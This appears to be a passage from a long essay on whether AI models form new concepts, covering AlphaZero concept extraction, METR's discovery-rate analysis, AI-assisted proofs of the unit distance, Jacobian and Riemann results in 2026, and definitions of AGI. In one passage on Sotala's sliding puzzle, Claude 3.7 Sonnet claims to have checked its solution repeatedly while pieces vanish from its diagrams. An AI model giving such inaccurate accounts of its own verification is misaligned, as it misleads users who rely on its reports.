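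The second problem is that there is too little text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than fifty times as many as talkie had. The supply of text from before 1931 is fixed, although libraries hold a good deal that nobody has digitised. Scanning software also makes many errors in old print, and talkie's developers found that models learned much less from scanned text than from careful human transcriptions. If such a model fails to find relativity, the most likely explanation is that the model is weak.

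Stricter filtering for leaks leaves less text for training, while looser filtering produces a more capable model whose successes are less trustworthy. Researchers could avoid both leaks and the shortage of text by giving a current model a recent training cutoff and comparing its proposals with what scientists publish afterwards. Modern text is plentiful, and the training data can't contain a theory that doesn't exist yet. Such a test would take years to produce a result on the scale of relativity, but much less time for smaller ideas.

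### New concepts from a chess program

A network that learns without human examples can avoid human concepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, learned by playing against itself, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues, including Hassabis, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that chess players did not have.

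They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, much as a steering vector does in a language model. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves, so the researchers compared the line of play it preferred with one it rejected. For each step t, let z⁺ₜ be the activations in the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those in the rejected one. They looked for a vector v that satisfied

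v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t,

while keeping the sum of the absolute sizes of v's components as small as possible. A vector that meets this condition picks out something that is consistently more present in the better line. Keeping it small favours an explanation that uses few of the network's features.

Many vectors found this way are useless or correspond to things every player knows, so the researchers applied two further tests. They tested whether a concept could be taught by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checking whether it chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. To test whether the concept was new, they compared the patterns in AlphaZero's games with those in games between strong human players, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns accounted for it better.

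Four leading grandmasters then tried positions based on the remaining concepts, saw AlphaZero's choices in those positions with no explanation in words, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. The study had only four players and no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that break with normal human priorities, which puts them near the boundary between combining concepts and forming new ones.

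Even so, this is among the best evidence that a neural network can form a useful concept that nobody gave it. AlphaZero could learn from millions of games that each ended in a definite result, an advantage that language models usually lack. It also could not describe what it had learned in words, so people had to extract the concept from its activations and find positions to illustrate it. Astra can write down the rules of a game it has just encountered, but human designers made those rules.

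Han and colleagues suspect that learning from human examples is part of what limits language models. They tested this with Go on a nine-by-nine board. One program learned only by trial and error. The other first imitated games by the top 100 players, then improved by trial and error, with a penalty for straying too far from what it had imitated. Developers often use a similar penalty to keep language models' text readable. The program without human examples won 66% of games against the other when the penalty was mild, and 92% when it was stricter. This supports their suspicion only in part, because they expect both programs to play equally well after enough training without the penalty.

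## What AI-assisted discoveries show about new ideas

Results from chess programs and artificial worlds don't settle whether language models have had new ideas about questions people care about. In an interview with a scientist, Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised almost everything people know hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought even a moderately intelligent person with such a memory would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and would find a cure that way. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* quotes him in full.

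Tyler Cowen, the economist behind the blog, joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections but nobody had asked for them. He later became less sure of this, and Patel had received no good answers. In 2026, models settled several well-known open problems in mathematics, so the premise of the question is now out of date. It is harder to say how new the ideas behind these results were, and there is much less evidence of discoveries outside mathematics.

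### The counterexamples people offered in 2025

The AI researcher Cole Wyeth made a stronger claim than Patel's. He wrote that language models had never done anything important, had proved no theorem anyone cared about, and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". In 2025 Abram Demski, who works on AI safety, asked readers for counterexamples. He thought they might exist because a model trained on a lot of text could infer facts that no single document states. As evidence he cited the experiment in which a model identified Paris from distances, but he noted that the experimenters already knew the answer.

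The replies were weak evidence, for different reasons. Demski himself had heard of a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work. A language model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a different set-up, which worked. The chemist couldn't find the idea anywhere online, but a failed search does not prove that an idea is new, and the story was hearsay. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported a novel idea from o1-pro, an OpenAI model, but he was known as an enthusiast, and nobody in the discussion could say whether the idea had been tested successfully.

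Another reply cited Google's AI co-scientist, which had proposed five research hypotheses to a team of biologists. One matched a result the team had confirmed but not published, and another was an idea they hadn't considered. A sceptic then found that the team had published a related finding and given it to the system, which made the match much less surprising.

Mathematics gave firmer examples because anyone could check the answers. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, used a language model to write millions of short programs and kept those that did well. It found 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid of 6,561 with no three in a line, which beat the previous record. A critic objected that the model was only one part of a larger search. Ghrist, Gould and Lopez reported that language models suggested a conjecture and, after the researchers had proved it themselves, found a more elegant proof.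 But the researchers had to pick that proof out of many wrong ones.

Wyeth told a reader that a proof of any open conjecture would count, provided nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose. He also said the standard was "conceptual knowledge production". The 2026 results clearly meet the first criterion, but a system can prove a conjecture without producing a concept.

This section distinguishes three kinds of work. In *search*, a system tries many candidates and keeps those that do well on a test, as in FunSearch. In *recombination*, it combines known methods in a way nobody had tried. The third kind is forming a *new concept*, an idea that other people can use on other problems, as physicists did with entropy.

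### How far the rate of discovery has changed

Individual successes attract attention whether or not discoveries are becoming more frequent, so Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes in the overall rate. For *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR on 14 August 2026, they collected public records of software vulnerabilities, mathematical results and improvements to algorithms. They found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of vulnerabilities, a likely one in mathematics and no clear one in algorithms.

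A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The next table shows how many vulnerabilities the makers of four widely used kinds of software disclosed.

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026, up to the date shown | Of these, credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 26 |

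The low AI counts for Firefox and Microsoft may reflect incomplete credits, or people may be searching harder. In cURL, a program for transferring data, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were in the lowest severity category. Figures from the security firm VulnCheck, quoted in the note, show that the number of newly disclosed flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers were known to exploit rose by 10%. Finding a flaw can take great skill, but most flaws belong to familiar types, so these discoveries are mainly evidence of better search.

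For mathematics, Cunningham and Rush used existing lists of open problems, which nobody had chosen to suit AI. AI helped resolve three of the listed problems in 2026: the Jacobian conjecture, a question about sieves, and half of a question about groups. They call this weak evidence of acceleration. The number of new combinatorics papers posted each month also rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but that count reflects how much people write more than how much they discover.

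The much longer list of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős shows a clear rise in solutions in 2026. However, its dates are unreliable, and it also shows a rise in 2024 that the note cannot explain.

The seven records of algorithmic progress showed no comparable change. One is the exponent ω, which measures how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Mathematicians lowered the best proven bound on ω from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but six improvements between 2010 and 2024 lowered it by only another 0.0024. Humans proved all of these bounds. AI systems set a record for training a small image classifier, cutting the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but earlier human records had made similar gains.

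Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling, since models had done well on individual optimisation problems. Companies may be keeping such improvements secret, or may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities. AI agents collected and analysed the note's data, and the authors expect that some mistakes remain.

Counts like these also can't separate new ideas from extra labour, since a thousand competent assistants with no original ideas would raise most of these counts. To tell the two apart, we have to look at how particular results came about.

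### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points.

Rescaling the grid gives more. The number 65 is the sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². In a large grid, most points therefore have 16 others at distance √65, once all the directions are counted. If the grid shrinks until √65 becomes 1, there are about 8n pairs. Larger numbers have more such sums, and by choosing them well Erdős obtained about

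n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs,

where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, and most experts believed him.

OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The model's proof did not include a value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that it can be 0.014. OpenAI says it was testing a general-purpose model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős problems.

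Nine mathematicians checked the proof, simplified it and wrote about it individually. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, explain the construction, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Treat each grid point (a, b) as a single number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers form a system with its own primes and factorisations.
2. Replace this system with an endless sequence of richer ones, chosen so that certain ordinary primes split into more and more factors.
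3. Combine the factors in different ways to make a great many numbers of size exactly 1.
4. Picture each system as a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions, and keep the lattice points inside a region of fixed size. Adding one of the size-1 numbers to a point often leads to another point in the region.
5. Project the points onto the plane, where each such pair is exactly 1 apart.

Almost every ingredient had already been published. Number theorists had known since the 1960s that suitable sequences of systems exist, and had used them to pack spheres and design codes. The trick for producing numbers of size 1 resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for another purpose. The new step was applying an endless sequence of systems to this problem.

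Sawin explains that people had missed the counterexample because someone generalising Erdős's grid would naturally pick one richer system and take larger and larger numbers from it. Every such system gives the same bound Erdős already had, so nothing suggests that changing the system will help. The model instead kept the numbers within a fixed size while the systems grew. Jacob Tsimerman had considered systems of growing complexity when he looked for a counterexample himself, but he found them too intimidating to pursue.

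The mathematicians disagreed somewhat about how original the result was. Arul Shankar thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, was surprised and impressed, but less so once he learned that the result was a counterexample and a natural extension of the old construction. He thought it had taught mathematicians that deep number theory bears on the problem, but had introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the right group of experts could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent reading the model's work, if they had been given a reason to look.

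Timothy Gowers offered a way to make the disagreement more exact. The difficulty of a proof, on his proposal, depends on how much help an expert would need to reconstruct it. If k is the length of the hints, measured in bits, and t is the time the expert then needs, a rough measure is

2ᵏ + t.

The first term is 2ᵏ because an expert without the hints could still search through all 2ᵏ possible sequences of k bits. Hints that are often useful get short codes. For the unit distance problem, Gowers suggested "look for a counterexample" and "take the best known construction and generalise it". Sawin added a more specific hint, to try systems of increasing complexity while keeping the primes within bounds. Gowers guessed that these hints are fairly short in total, though perhaps not quite enough for a complete proof. He thought the proof of a related conjecture by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would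 need far more, because it used several unexpected ideas.

Gowers recognised that hints are easy to write once the answer is known. "Look for a counterexample" takes one bit to state, but it was worth much more than that to experts who had hardly considered that the conjecture might be false. Tsimerman likewise warned against calling a proof obvious after seeing it finished.

The result is best described as recombination built around an unexpected choice. It is also very close to what Patel asked for, since the model connected two bodies of knowledge that few people had both studied closely and thought to combine. But somebody gave the model the problem, and it reasoned in text, writing at one point that "number fields deserve a closer look" (number fields are the systems used in the construction). The discovery is therefore not evidence that models can make such connections out of context.

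### Three more problems from the lists

The *Jacobian conjecture* concerns maps that move points by formulas built from addition and multiplication. For example, one such map takes (x, y) to (x + y², y), and the map that takes (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space around each point, and for this example it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a formula of the same type will undo the map.

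In 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude Fable found a counterexample that works in three or more dimensions. It settled one of the problems Stephen Smale listed in 1998 for the coming century.

Such a counterexample is hard to find but easy to check. With complex numbers, a map that breaks the conjecture must send two different points to the same place, so anyone can check it by calculating the determinant and trying the two points. Search works well when answers are easy to check, but there are far too many possible formulas to try blindly. The formula alone isn't enough to tell whether a new idea narrowed the search, or who had that idea, so classifying this discovery as search is provisional. METR credits Alpöge and the model jointly.

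The other two problems come from a list of 100 by the Oxford mathematician Ben Green. One is about what is left of a list of whole numbers after removing, for each of many primes, the numbers with about half of the possible remainders. For the prime 7, for instance, this might mean removing every number that leaves a remainder of 1, 2 or 3 when divided by 7. If each prime removed about half of what the others had left, almost nothing would survive. Liam Price and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro showed that more can survive than Green's question allowed. This too is a counterexample to an expectation, and Green had already set the target in his question.

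The remaining problem concerns *groups*, which are collections of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is *sofic* if rearrangements of a finite set of objects can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. Nobody knew whether every group was sofic until OpenAI's Astra constructed one that is not. Green also asked about a broader class, the hyperlinear groups, and METR lists that half of the question as still open.

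Proving that a group is non-sofic takes much more than luck or a few checks, because the proof has to rule out every possible approximation of the group by permutations of finite sets, and there are infinitely many. The result therefore involved at least a recombination of existing ideas. If it also contains a new concept, group theorists will presumably start using the construction elsewhere.

Green had marked 13 problems on his list as solved between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. When METR published its note, he had not yet marked these two as solved, so their solutions were less established than the unit distance result, which a group of experts had worked through and rewritten.

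### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function adds up powers of the whole numbers,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

and mathematicians extend it to values of s for which this sum has no limit. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann observed that the values of s at which the function is zero control how the primes are distributed. He thought it very likely that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. A proof of this became probably the most famous goal in mathematics.

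In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's zeros lie where Riemann expected, and the model raised that minimum to 67.2%, drawing on decades of earlier research. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the result a significant advance, but said that a proof of the hypothesis was no closer.

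It is hard to say who supplied the ideas, because the sources describe the human's role differently. Anthropic, quoted by METR, said that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" and left the mathematical choices to it. The paper, which lists Claude as its author, says that Sumner "guided the investigation". Both descriptions can be true, since someone can encourage a model to continue or change direction without supplying any mathematics.

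Three months later, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and was not written as a paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proves the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and had several independent programs check the proof. They ended by hoping that mathematicians would help explain the new ideas in it.

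Alpöge's own note gives the best evidence of where those ideas came from. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement for a simpler kind of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers. His argument relies on a technique from calculus that has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge says he had Claude combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided it to the right setting for the full problem. Their substitute for the calculus was a long chain of *theta lifts*, which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another.

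Alpöge considers the length of the chain Claude's most surprising contribution. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed √X lifts, or a thousand when X is a million. He writes that there were tens of such moments, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

The mathematician's account is that he contributed part of the approach and Claude worked out some of the decisive steps. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, who compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. But the mathematician giving this account works for Anthropic, and he may not be able to judge all of it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admits he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. A full written version of the claimed proof would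 be more than 250,000 pages long.

In March 2026 Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had told Patel that he expected a proof to require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two areas that had seemed unrelated, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge's description of the proof fits the second possibility well, because he calls the argument a descendant of Stepanov's, carried over with tools from another part of number theory.

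The long chain of lifts could also be a new concept. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively. The chain will count as a new concept if it survives that simplification and helps solve other problems, but if a short argument replaces it, it will look more like a very long calculation. A computer check cannot settle this, because it shows only that the steps are valid.

### Failures, borrowed ideas and comparison with people

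The public sees a heavily selected set of results. Daniel Litt, one of the nine who wrote about the unit distance proof, observed that the best autonomous work had come from running models on whole lists of problems, some of which they solved. Wood added that published successes leave out the times a model claimed a proof and was wrong. A model that solves only one open problem in 200 would produce 20 discoveries from a list of 4,000.

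According to Resident's *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and, on 6 October 2026, published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each group settled one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. But OpenAI published only results it considered significant, so this is not a reliable success rate.

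A mathematician writing in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* reports that OpenAI has retracted some of the manuscripts because of mistakes, but thinks that others, if correct, would be good enough for a Fields Medal, the discipline's highest honour. The effect on mathematicians was already considerable. Vanguard's *AI challenges Mathematics by solving the unsolvable* (2026) reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the medal in 2022, told colleagues that all his avenues of research were gone.

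One real success refutes Wyeth's claim of "precisely zero", regardless of the failures. The failures matter a great deal to the claim that models have new ideas too rarely to be useful. They matter less in mathematics than elsewhere, because a computer can quickly reject wrong proofs written in Lean, while a biologist who receives a hundred hypotheses may need months to test each one.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain by selection than the other results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, argued that one could previously suspect AI of solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. But people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the result to watch for, so it wasn't chosen as the target afterwards. This doesn't show that the ideas in the proof were new.

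Another difficulty is that the idea may already be in the literature. When a mathematician doesn't cite similar work, colleagues assume the mathematician didn't know about it. Wood points out that nobody can assume this about a model trained on nearly all of the literature. The unit distance proof did not cite several closely related papers. Victor Wang thinks the model's written reasoning suggests it used one of them, on controlling how primes split in infinite sequences of number systems. A search for the exact result would still have found nothing, because the parts were in different papers. This supports calling the work recombination. It also means that a reader who knows only one of the fields may think a model is more inventive than it is.

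People are a high standard to compare models against, but they also work mostly with existing ideas. Litt mentions well-known problems, such as the sensitivity conjecture, that mathematicians solved with short, clever arguments after years of effort. If a mathematician had submitted the unit distance paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, Gowers would have recommended it without hesitation. A definition of originality that excludes the model's proof would also exclude much respected human research.

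A model's success also doesn't show that people could not have done the same. On the day Alpöge released his proof, an unfinished proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo also became public. Masullo, an independent mathematician, had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, using a completely different approach. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, found it credible and without major gaps, though Masullo says the draft is not fit to submit. Conrad also called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it.

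### Finding the question

In every case so far, people supplied the problem, and formulating a good problem takes much of the thinking. The question about sofic groups existed only because Mikhail Gromov had described such groups in 1999 and Benjamin Weiss had named them the following year. They noticed that many different groups shared a useful property, and saw that it was worth asking whether all groups had it. Astra answered the question with a group that lacks this property, but did not have to come up with the concept itself.

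MRI scanners used to need many measurements to make one image. In the 2000s, researchers asked whether a scanner could work with far fewer, since much of what it measured was similar, and they developed a new field called compressed sensing to show that it could. The mathematician writing for CNA believes that current models would not have known to ask this question, though nobody has tested this by giving a model the state of the field in 2000. Lists of open problems cannot measure the achievement of coming up with a new question, because they include only questions somebody has already asked.

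Litt notes that many people in his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, work on long research programmes rather than separate problems. The hard part there is often building a theory in which the right questions can be stated. He wrote in May 2026 that AI had made minimal impact on that area so far, but that he did not expect this to last. Gowers guessed that models would soon become good at building theories, framing definitions and asking interesting questions. The conjecture in the paper by Ghrist and his co-authors is a small early example of a model proposing a question, but people chose it from the model's suggestions.

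*We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries*, a June 2025 RAND commentary, makes a similar distinction in science between solving a known problem and producing a new idea. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, solved a very hard computational problem that people already understood. An idea like natural selection, which people can grasp once someone explains it and then develop further, would be more convincing evidence of discovery. The author had found no language model that had produced such an idea, and predicted years of argument about how much credit models deserve.

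In mathematics, this prediction underestimated how soon models would produce results that experts accept as correct and important, although the argument about credit continues. The prediction has been more accurate outside mathematics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries remains short, and cites three areas of biomedicine in which researchers validated work by Google's AI co-scientist. Some of this difference may be because experiments take longer than proofs. But a biologist also has to decide what to measure and how to group the results, often before there is a precise statement for a model to prove.

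## Arguments over whether general intelligence needs these abilities

Suppose a system could prove famous theorems but could not work out what a biologist ought to measure. People who would deny that it was generally intelligent usually have an argument of this form in mind:

1. General intelligence requires a certain ability, such as out-of-context reasoning or novel concept formation.
2. Language models lack this ability.
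3. More training of the kind they already get will not supply it.
4. So language models will not become generally intelligent unless someone adds something new.

The argument that models lack general intelligence because they lack one of these abilities is valid only if the ability is defined the same way throughout, and often it isn't. If concept formation means forming at least one useful new concept, general intelligence may well require it, but a single success would show that models can do it. If it means forming concepts as good as entropy, models probably can't, but nor can almost any person, and people are the only agreed example of general intelligence. The argument therefore works only for an ability that ordinary people have and models lack.

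Even if the argument is sound, it does not establish when general intelligence will arrive. The new ingredient might be a change in training that a company makes next year, or an idea that takes forty years to find.

### Having an idea and copying one

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risks of AI, proposed an ability that fits the argument in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Abram Demski. In Benson-Tilsen's terms, a person gets an idea *originarily* if it arises in their own thinking, and non-originarily if, for example, they copy it from somebody else. Novel ideas are always originary, but people can also get an idea originarily by reinventing something that already exists.

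His example is a child's concept of a chair. He thinks children mostly work out for themselves that certain objects belong together, and learn the word "chair" afterwards. Language models, in his view, get the concept from text whose writers had already grouped the objects.

This answers the objection that people hardly ever form new concepts. Few people form one that is new to history, but on Benson-Tilsen's account every child forms a great many originarily. But he gives no evidence from developmental psychology, and he grants that words also play an important part in thinking. Children raised with different kinship systems learn to group their relatives differently, so they must get some of their concepts from the people around them.

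Some neural networks pass his test. The small transformers that learned a map from distances between artificial cities did not copy the map from anyone, and AlphaZero did not copy its chess concepts. But these systems formed their ideas in worlds with few regularities to find. The case against language models has to be that they form few ideas of their own across the range of subjects that people can think about.

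The blogger Andy Masley reaches a similar view by arguing against the popular claim that AI can't create new knowledge. He argues that if knowledge is justified true belief, new knowledge is easy to create. He asked Claude how many restaurant orders of avocado toast would pay for the renovation of Union Station in Washington, and Claude answered roughly half a billion. Probably nobody had known this before, though two web searches would have been enough to work it out.

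Masley thinks people who make the claim really mean new *concepts*. He finds it hard to imagine a current model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training data hinted at them, and he thinks forming radically new concepts is probably necessary for full human intelligence. The mathematical results of 2026 are much better than a trivial sum, but most of them are still new knowledge in Masley's sense rather than new concepts, since they answer questions people had stated in existing terms.

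One of Masley's readers replied that people don't invent concepts from nothing either. Einstein had predecessors, and negative numbers developed in pieces over a long time. This history makes the test unfair to a single model, though it doesn't show that nobody formed a new concept. If negative numbers took many people several generations, the model should get a comparable amount of time and a chance to build on its own earlier work.

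Benson-Tilsen ran into the same difficulty with his own test. He had suggested removing every mention of angular momentum from a model's training text, then seeing whether the model could reason about it after a few examples. When a reader pressed him, he found the test badly specified. The concept of angular momentum had developed gradually alongside others, such as the cross product of two vectors, and it was unclear how many of these to remove as well.

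### Why doing more tasks might not be progress

Many people who expect general intelligence to arrive soon point out that models can do far more than they could a few years ago, including tasks that seem increasingly creative. Benson-Tilsen asks what justifies projecting this trend onto truly novel work. When models learned to converse fluently, people concluded that the models were more generally intelligent than expected. He thinks people should also have concluded that fluent conversation requires less general intelligence than they had supposed.

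The disagreement can be put in terms of probability. Let G be the hypothesis that a model has the core of general intelligence, and T the observation that it does many tasks well. Then

odds of G after seeing T = odds of G before × P(T | G) ÷ P(T | not G).

Someone who gives G a probability of 5%, and thinks such performance is 20 times as likely if G is true as if it is false, should raise that probability to about 51% after seeing the performance. If imitating human text can produce much the same performance without G, the ratio might be only 2, and the probability would rise to just under 10%. Benson-Tilsen argues that the ratio is small for tasks people have written about at length. It should be larger for a proof of an open conjecture, because there is no finished answer to imitate.

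Benson-Tilsen also explains why imitation might not teach a model to have ideas. Mathematicians publish their results and leave out the false starts, and only a few, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, have written much about how they think. A model trained on the published work gets the new ideas without the process that produced them. He argues that the recent rise in ability reflects a large gain from training on human writing, which companies can make only once.

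### What definitions of general intelligence require

Whether either ability is necessary depends partly on the definition of general intelligence. François Chollet, the designer of ARC-AGI, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill by itself is a poor measure, because developers can buy it with enough data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His full formula averages over many tasks and ways of learning them, but its central ratio is roughly

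generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

A person who plays a new game well after ten minutes scores higher on this measure than a program that reaches the same standard after a million games. Chollet's definition doesn't mention concept formation, but a learner who quickly finds the right concept needs less experience, so in practice a highly intelligent system would have to be good at it. The definition gives no extra credit for reasoning without writing. It also leaves open the hard question of how to count pretraining. GPT-6 Astra learned ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people, but it had been trained on more text than any person could read, while people start with whatever evolution has built into them.

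Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad areas, including mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory, from a psychological theory of human abilities and weighted each at 10%. GPT-5 scored 57% overall but zero for storing new long-term memories.

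A system has to infer unfamiliar rules to do well under this definition, but it doesn't have to produce an idea no one has had before, which most well-educated adults never do. The definition doesn't list out-of-context reasoning as a requirement, but its memory requirement is related, because a system that stores nothing after training can't later draw conclusions from what it encounters.

OpenAI's charter takes a third approach and defines AGI only by results, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system could meet this definition by copying, by brute search or with the help of tools.

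| Definition | What counts | Need for concept formation | Need for OOCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Efficiency in acquiring skills | Indirect, because good concepts save experience | None |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Proficiency in ten areas of cognition | Must infer unfamiliar rules | Not named, but must retain new information |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most valuable work | Only as far as the work demands it | None |
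| Benson-Tilsen | Changing the world as humanity does, by learning how to find things out | Central | None |

Definitions based on performance are easier to apply, but they depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that "on the wrong benchmark, a calculator is superintelligent." The weakness of definitions based on how a system works, such as Benson-Tilsen's, is that a system could do nearly every job and still not qualify, and an employer might reasonably question whether that distinction matters.

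None of the four definitions requires OOCR. It is also unclear what such a requirement would mean for people, since an hour of silent thought is very different from one forward pass through a network. But general intelligence plausibly requires a reliable way to notice that a stored fact is relevant when nothing in the immediate context points to it. OOCR is one way to do that, and a written search like Gwern's daydreaming loop might be another.

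### Failures that seem out of character

A model that had never seen Nadia's name beside Odersky's could connect them, so it is false that language models lack out-of-context reasoning entirely. Anyone defending the premise that models lack either out-of-context reasoning or novel concept formation therefore has to argue that the models' abilities are unreliable. Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) does this by collecting mistakes that are surprising given what else the models could do.

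In one test, the models had to slide six labelled pieces on a three-by-three board into a given arrangement in as few moves as possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer included claims that it had checked the solution several times, but pieces disappeared from its diagrams and later reappeared. Four other models made illegal diagonal moves. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum, but the puzzle can be solved in 15.

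Claude did much better when Sotala first asked how one would solve such puzzles in general. It described a suitable search method, and once he gave it the positions, it wrote a program and found the 15-move solution. So it had already known a suitable method but had not thought to use it. This is close to Patel's complaint, although here Claude had failed to connect a puzzle in the prompt with a standard technique, rather than to connect two facts in memory.

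Sotala found similar lapses in fiction written by Claude. He asked it to write a character aged two or three, and in a separate conversation Claude judged the character to be between four and seven. In another story, Claude had federal agents pose as health inspectors to enter a hospital, even though they could have used their own legal authority. He suspects that models apply familiar patterns without looking closely at the particular case. The October 2025 post *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* describes the same impression as a kind of sleepwalking, in which a model responds to a blend of similar problems from its training instead of the actual one.

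Readers pointed out that people often fail to generalise too. Students who learn to solve a puzzle often don't recognise it once the names and appearance change, and most don't apply what they learned at school in a new setting unless prompted. One reader also noted that police agencies do sometimes pose as other agencies. These replies show that people generalise less well than Sotala's argument suggests, but don't explain why pieces disappear from a diagram.

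Sotala said that later success on his examples would not change his mind at all, because developers could easily train a model on any particular mistake once he had published it. That is reasonable for those exact examples, but a theory that explains every failure and discounts every success would be impossible to refute. Sotala avoided this problem by saying he would change his mind if generalisation again improved with larger models as quickly as it once had.

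He changed his mind about part of the argument within days. He had been about 70% confident that reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, would not fix the underlying problem. While answering a reader, he stopped to consider the question from the opposite side, and realised that a model could learn to do the same and to check whether anything it had written contradicted what came before. His confidence fell to 30% at most, though he still expected AGI to need at least a few breakthroughs.

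The sliding puzzle itself did not last long as an example. A reader reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's o4-mini-high had solved it at the first attempt, probably by running a search program. There is also a short proof that 15 moves is the minimum. The distances between the pieces' starting and final squares, counted in single steps, are

2 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 15,

and each move brings one piece at most one step closer. The model didn't notice this argument. For someone who wants the puzzle solved, the omission makes no difference. For Sotala's argument it is more interesting than the solution, because seeing why 15 is the minimum depends on finding a helpful way to describe the board.

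All these models are now several generations old. Later results, such as Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, make it hard to argue that models can't handle unfamiliar problems. But models may still fall back on stock patterns in messy situations, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when it misjudged who was in charge in a workplace chat.

### Demski's case that training can go further

Demski accepted several of the sceptics' points. He agreed that the models of 2025 did poorly on novel tasks, needed much more data than people, and couldn't do a great deal that a person with the same knowledge could. When he asked them about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, they explained the textbook material well but made basic mistakes as soon as he wanted something slightly new. Their attempts to prove new theorems usually assumed the conclusion somewhere.

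But he denied that these failings were permanent, because "more of the same training" had not stayed the same. He describes each change of method as raising the highest level that models could hope to reach:

- Pretraining can take a model roughly as far as the work that people produce in quantity.
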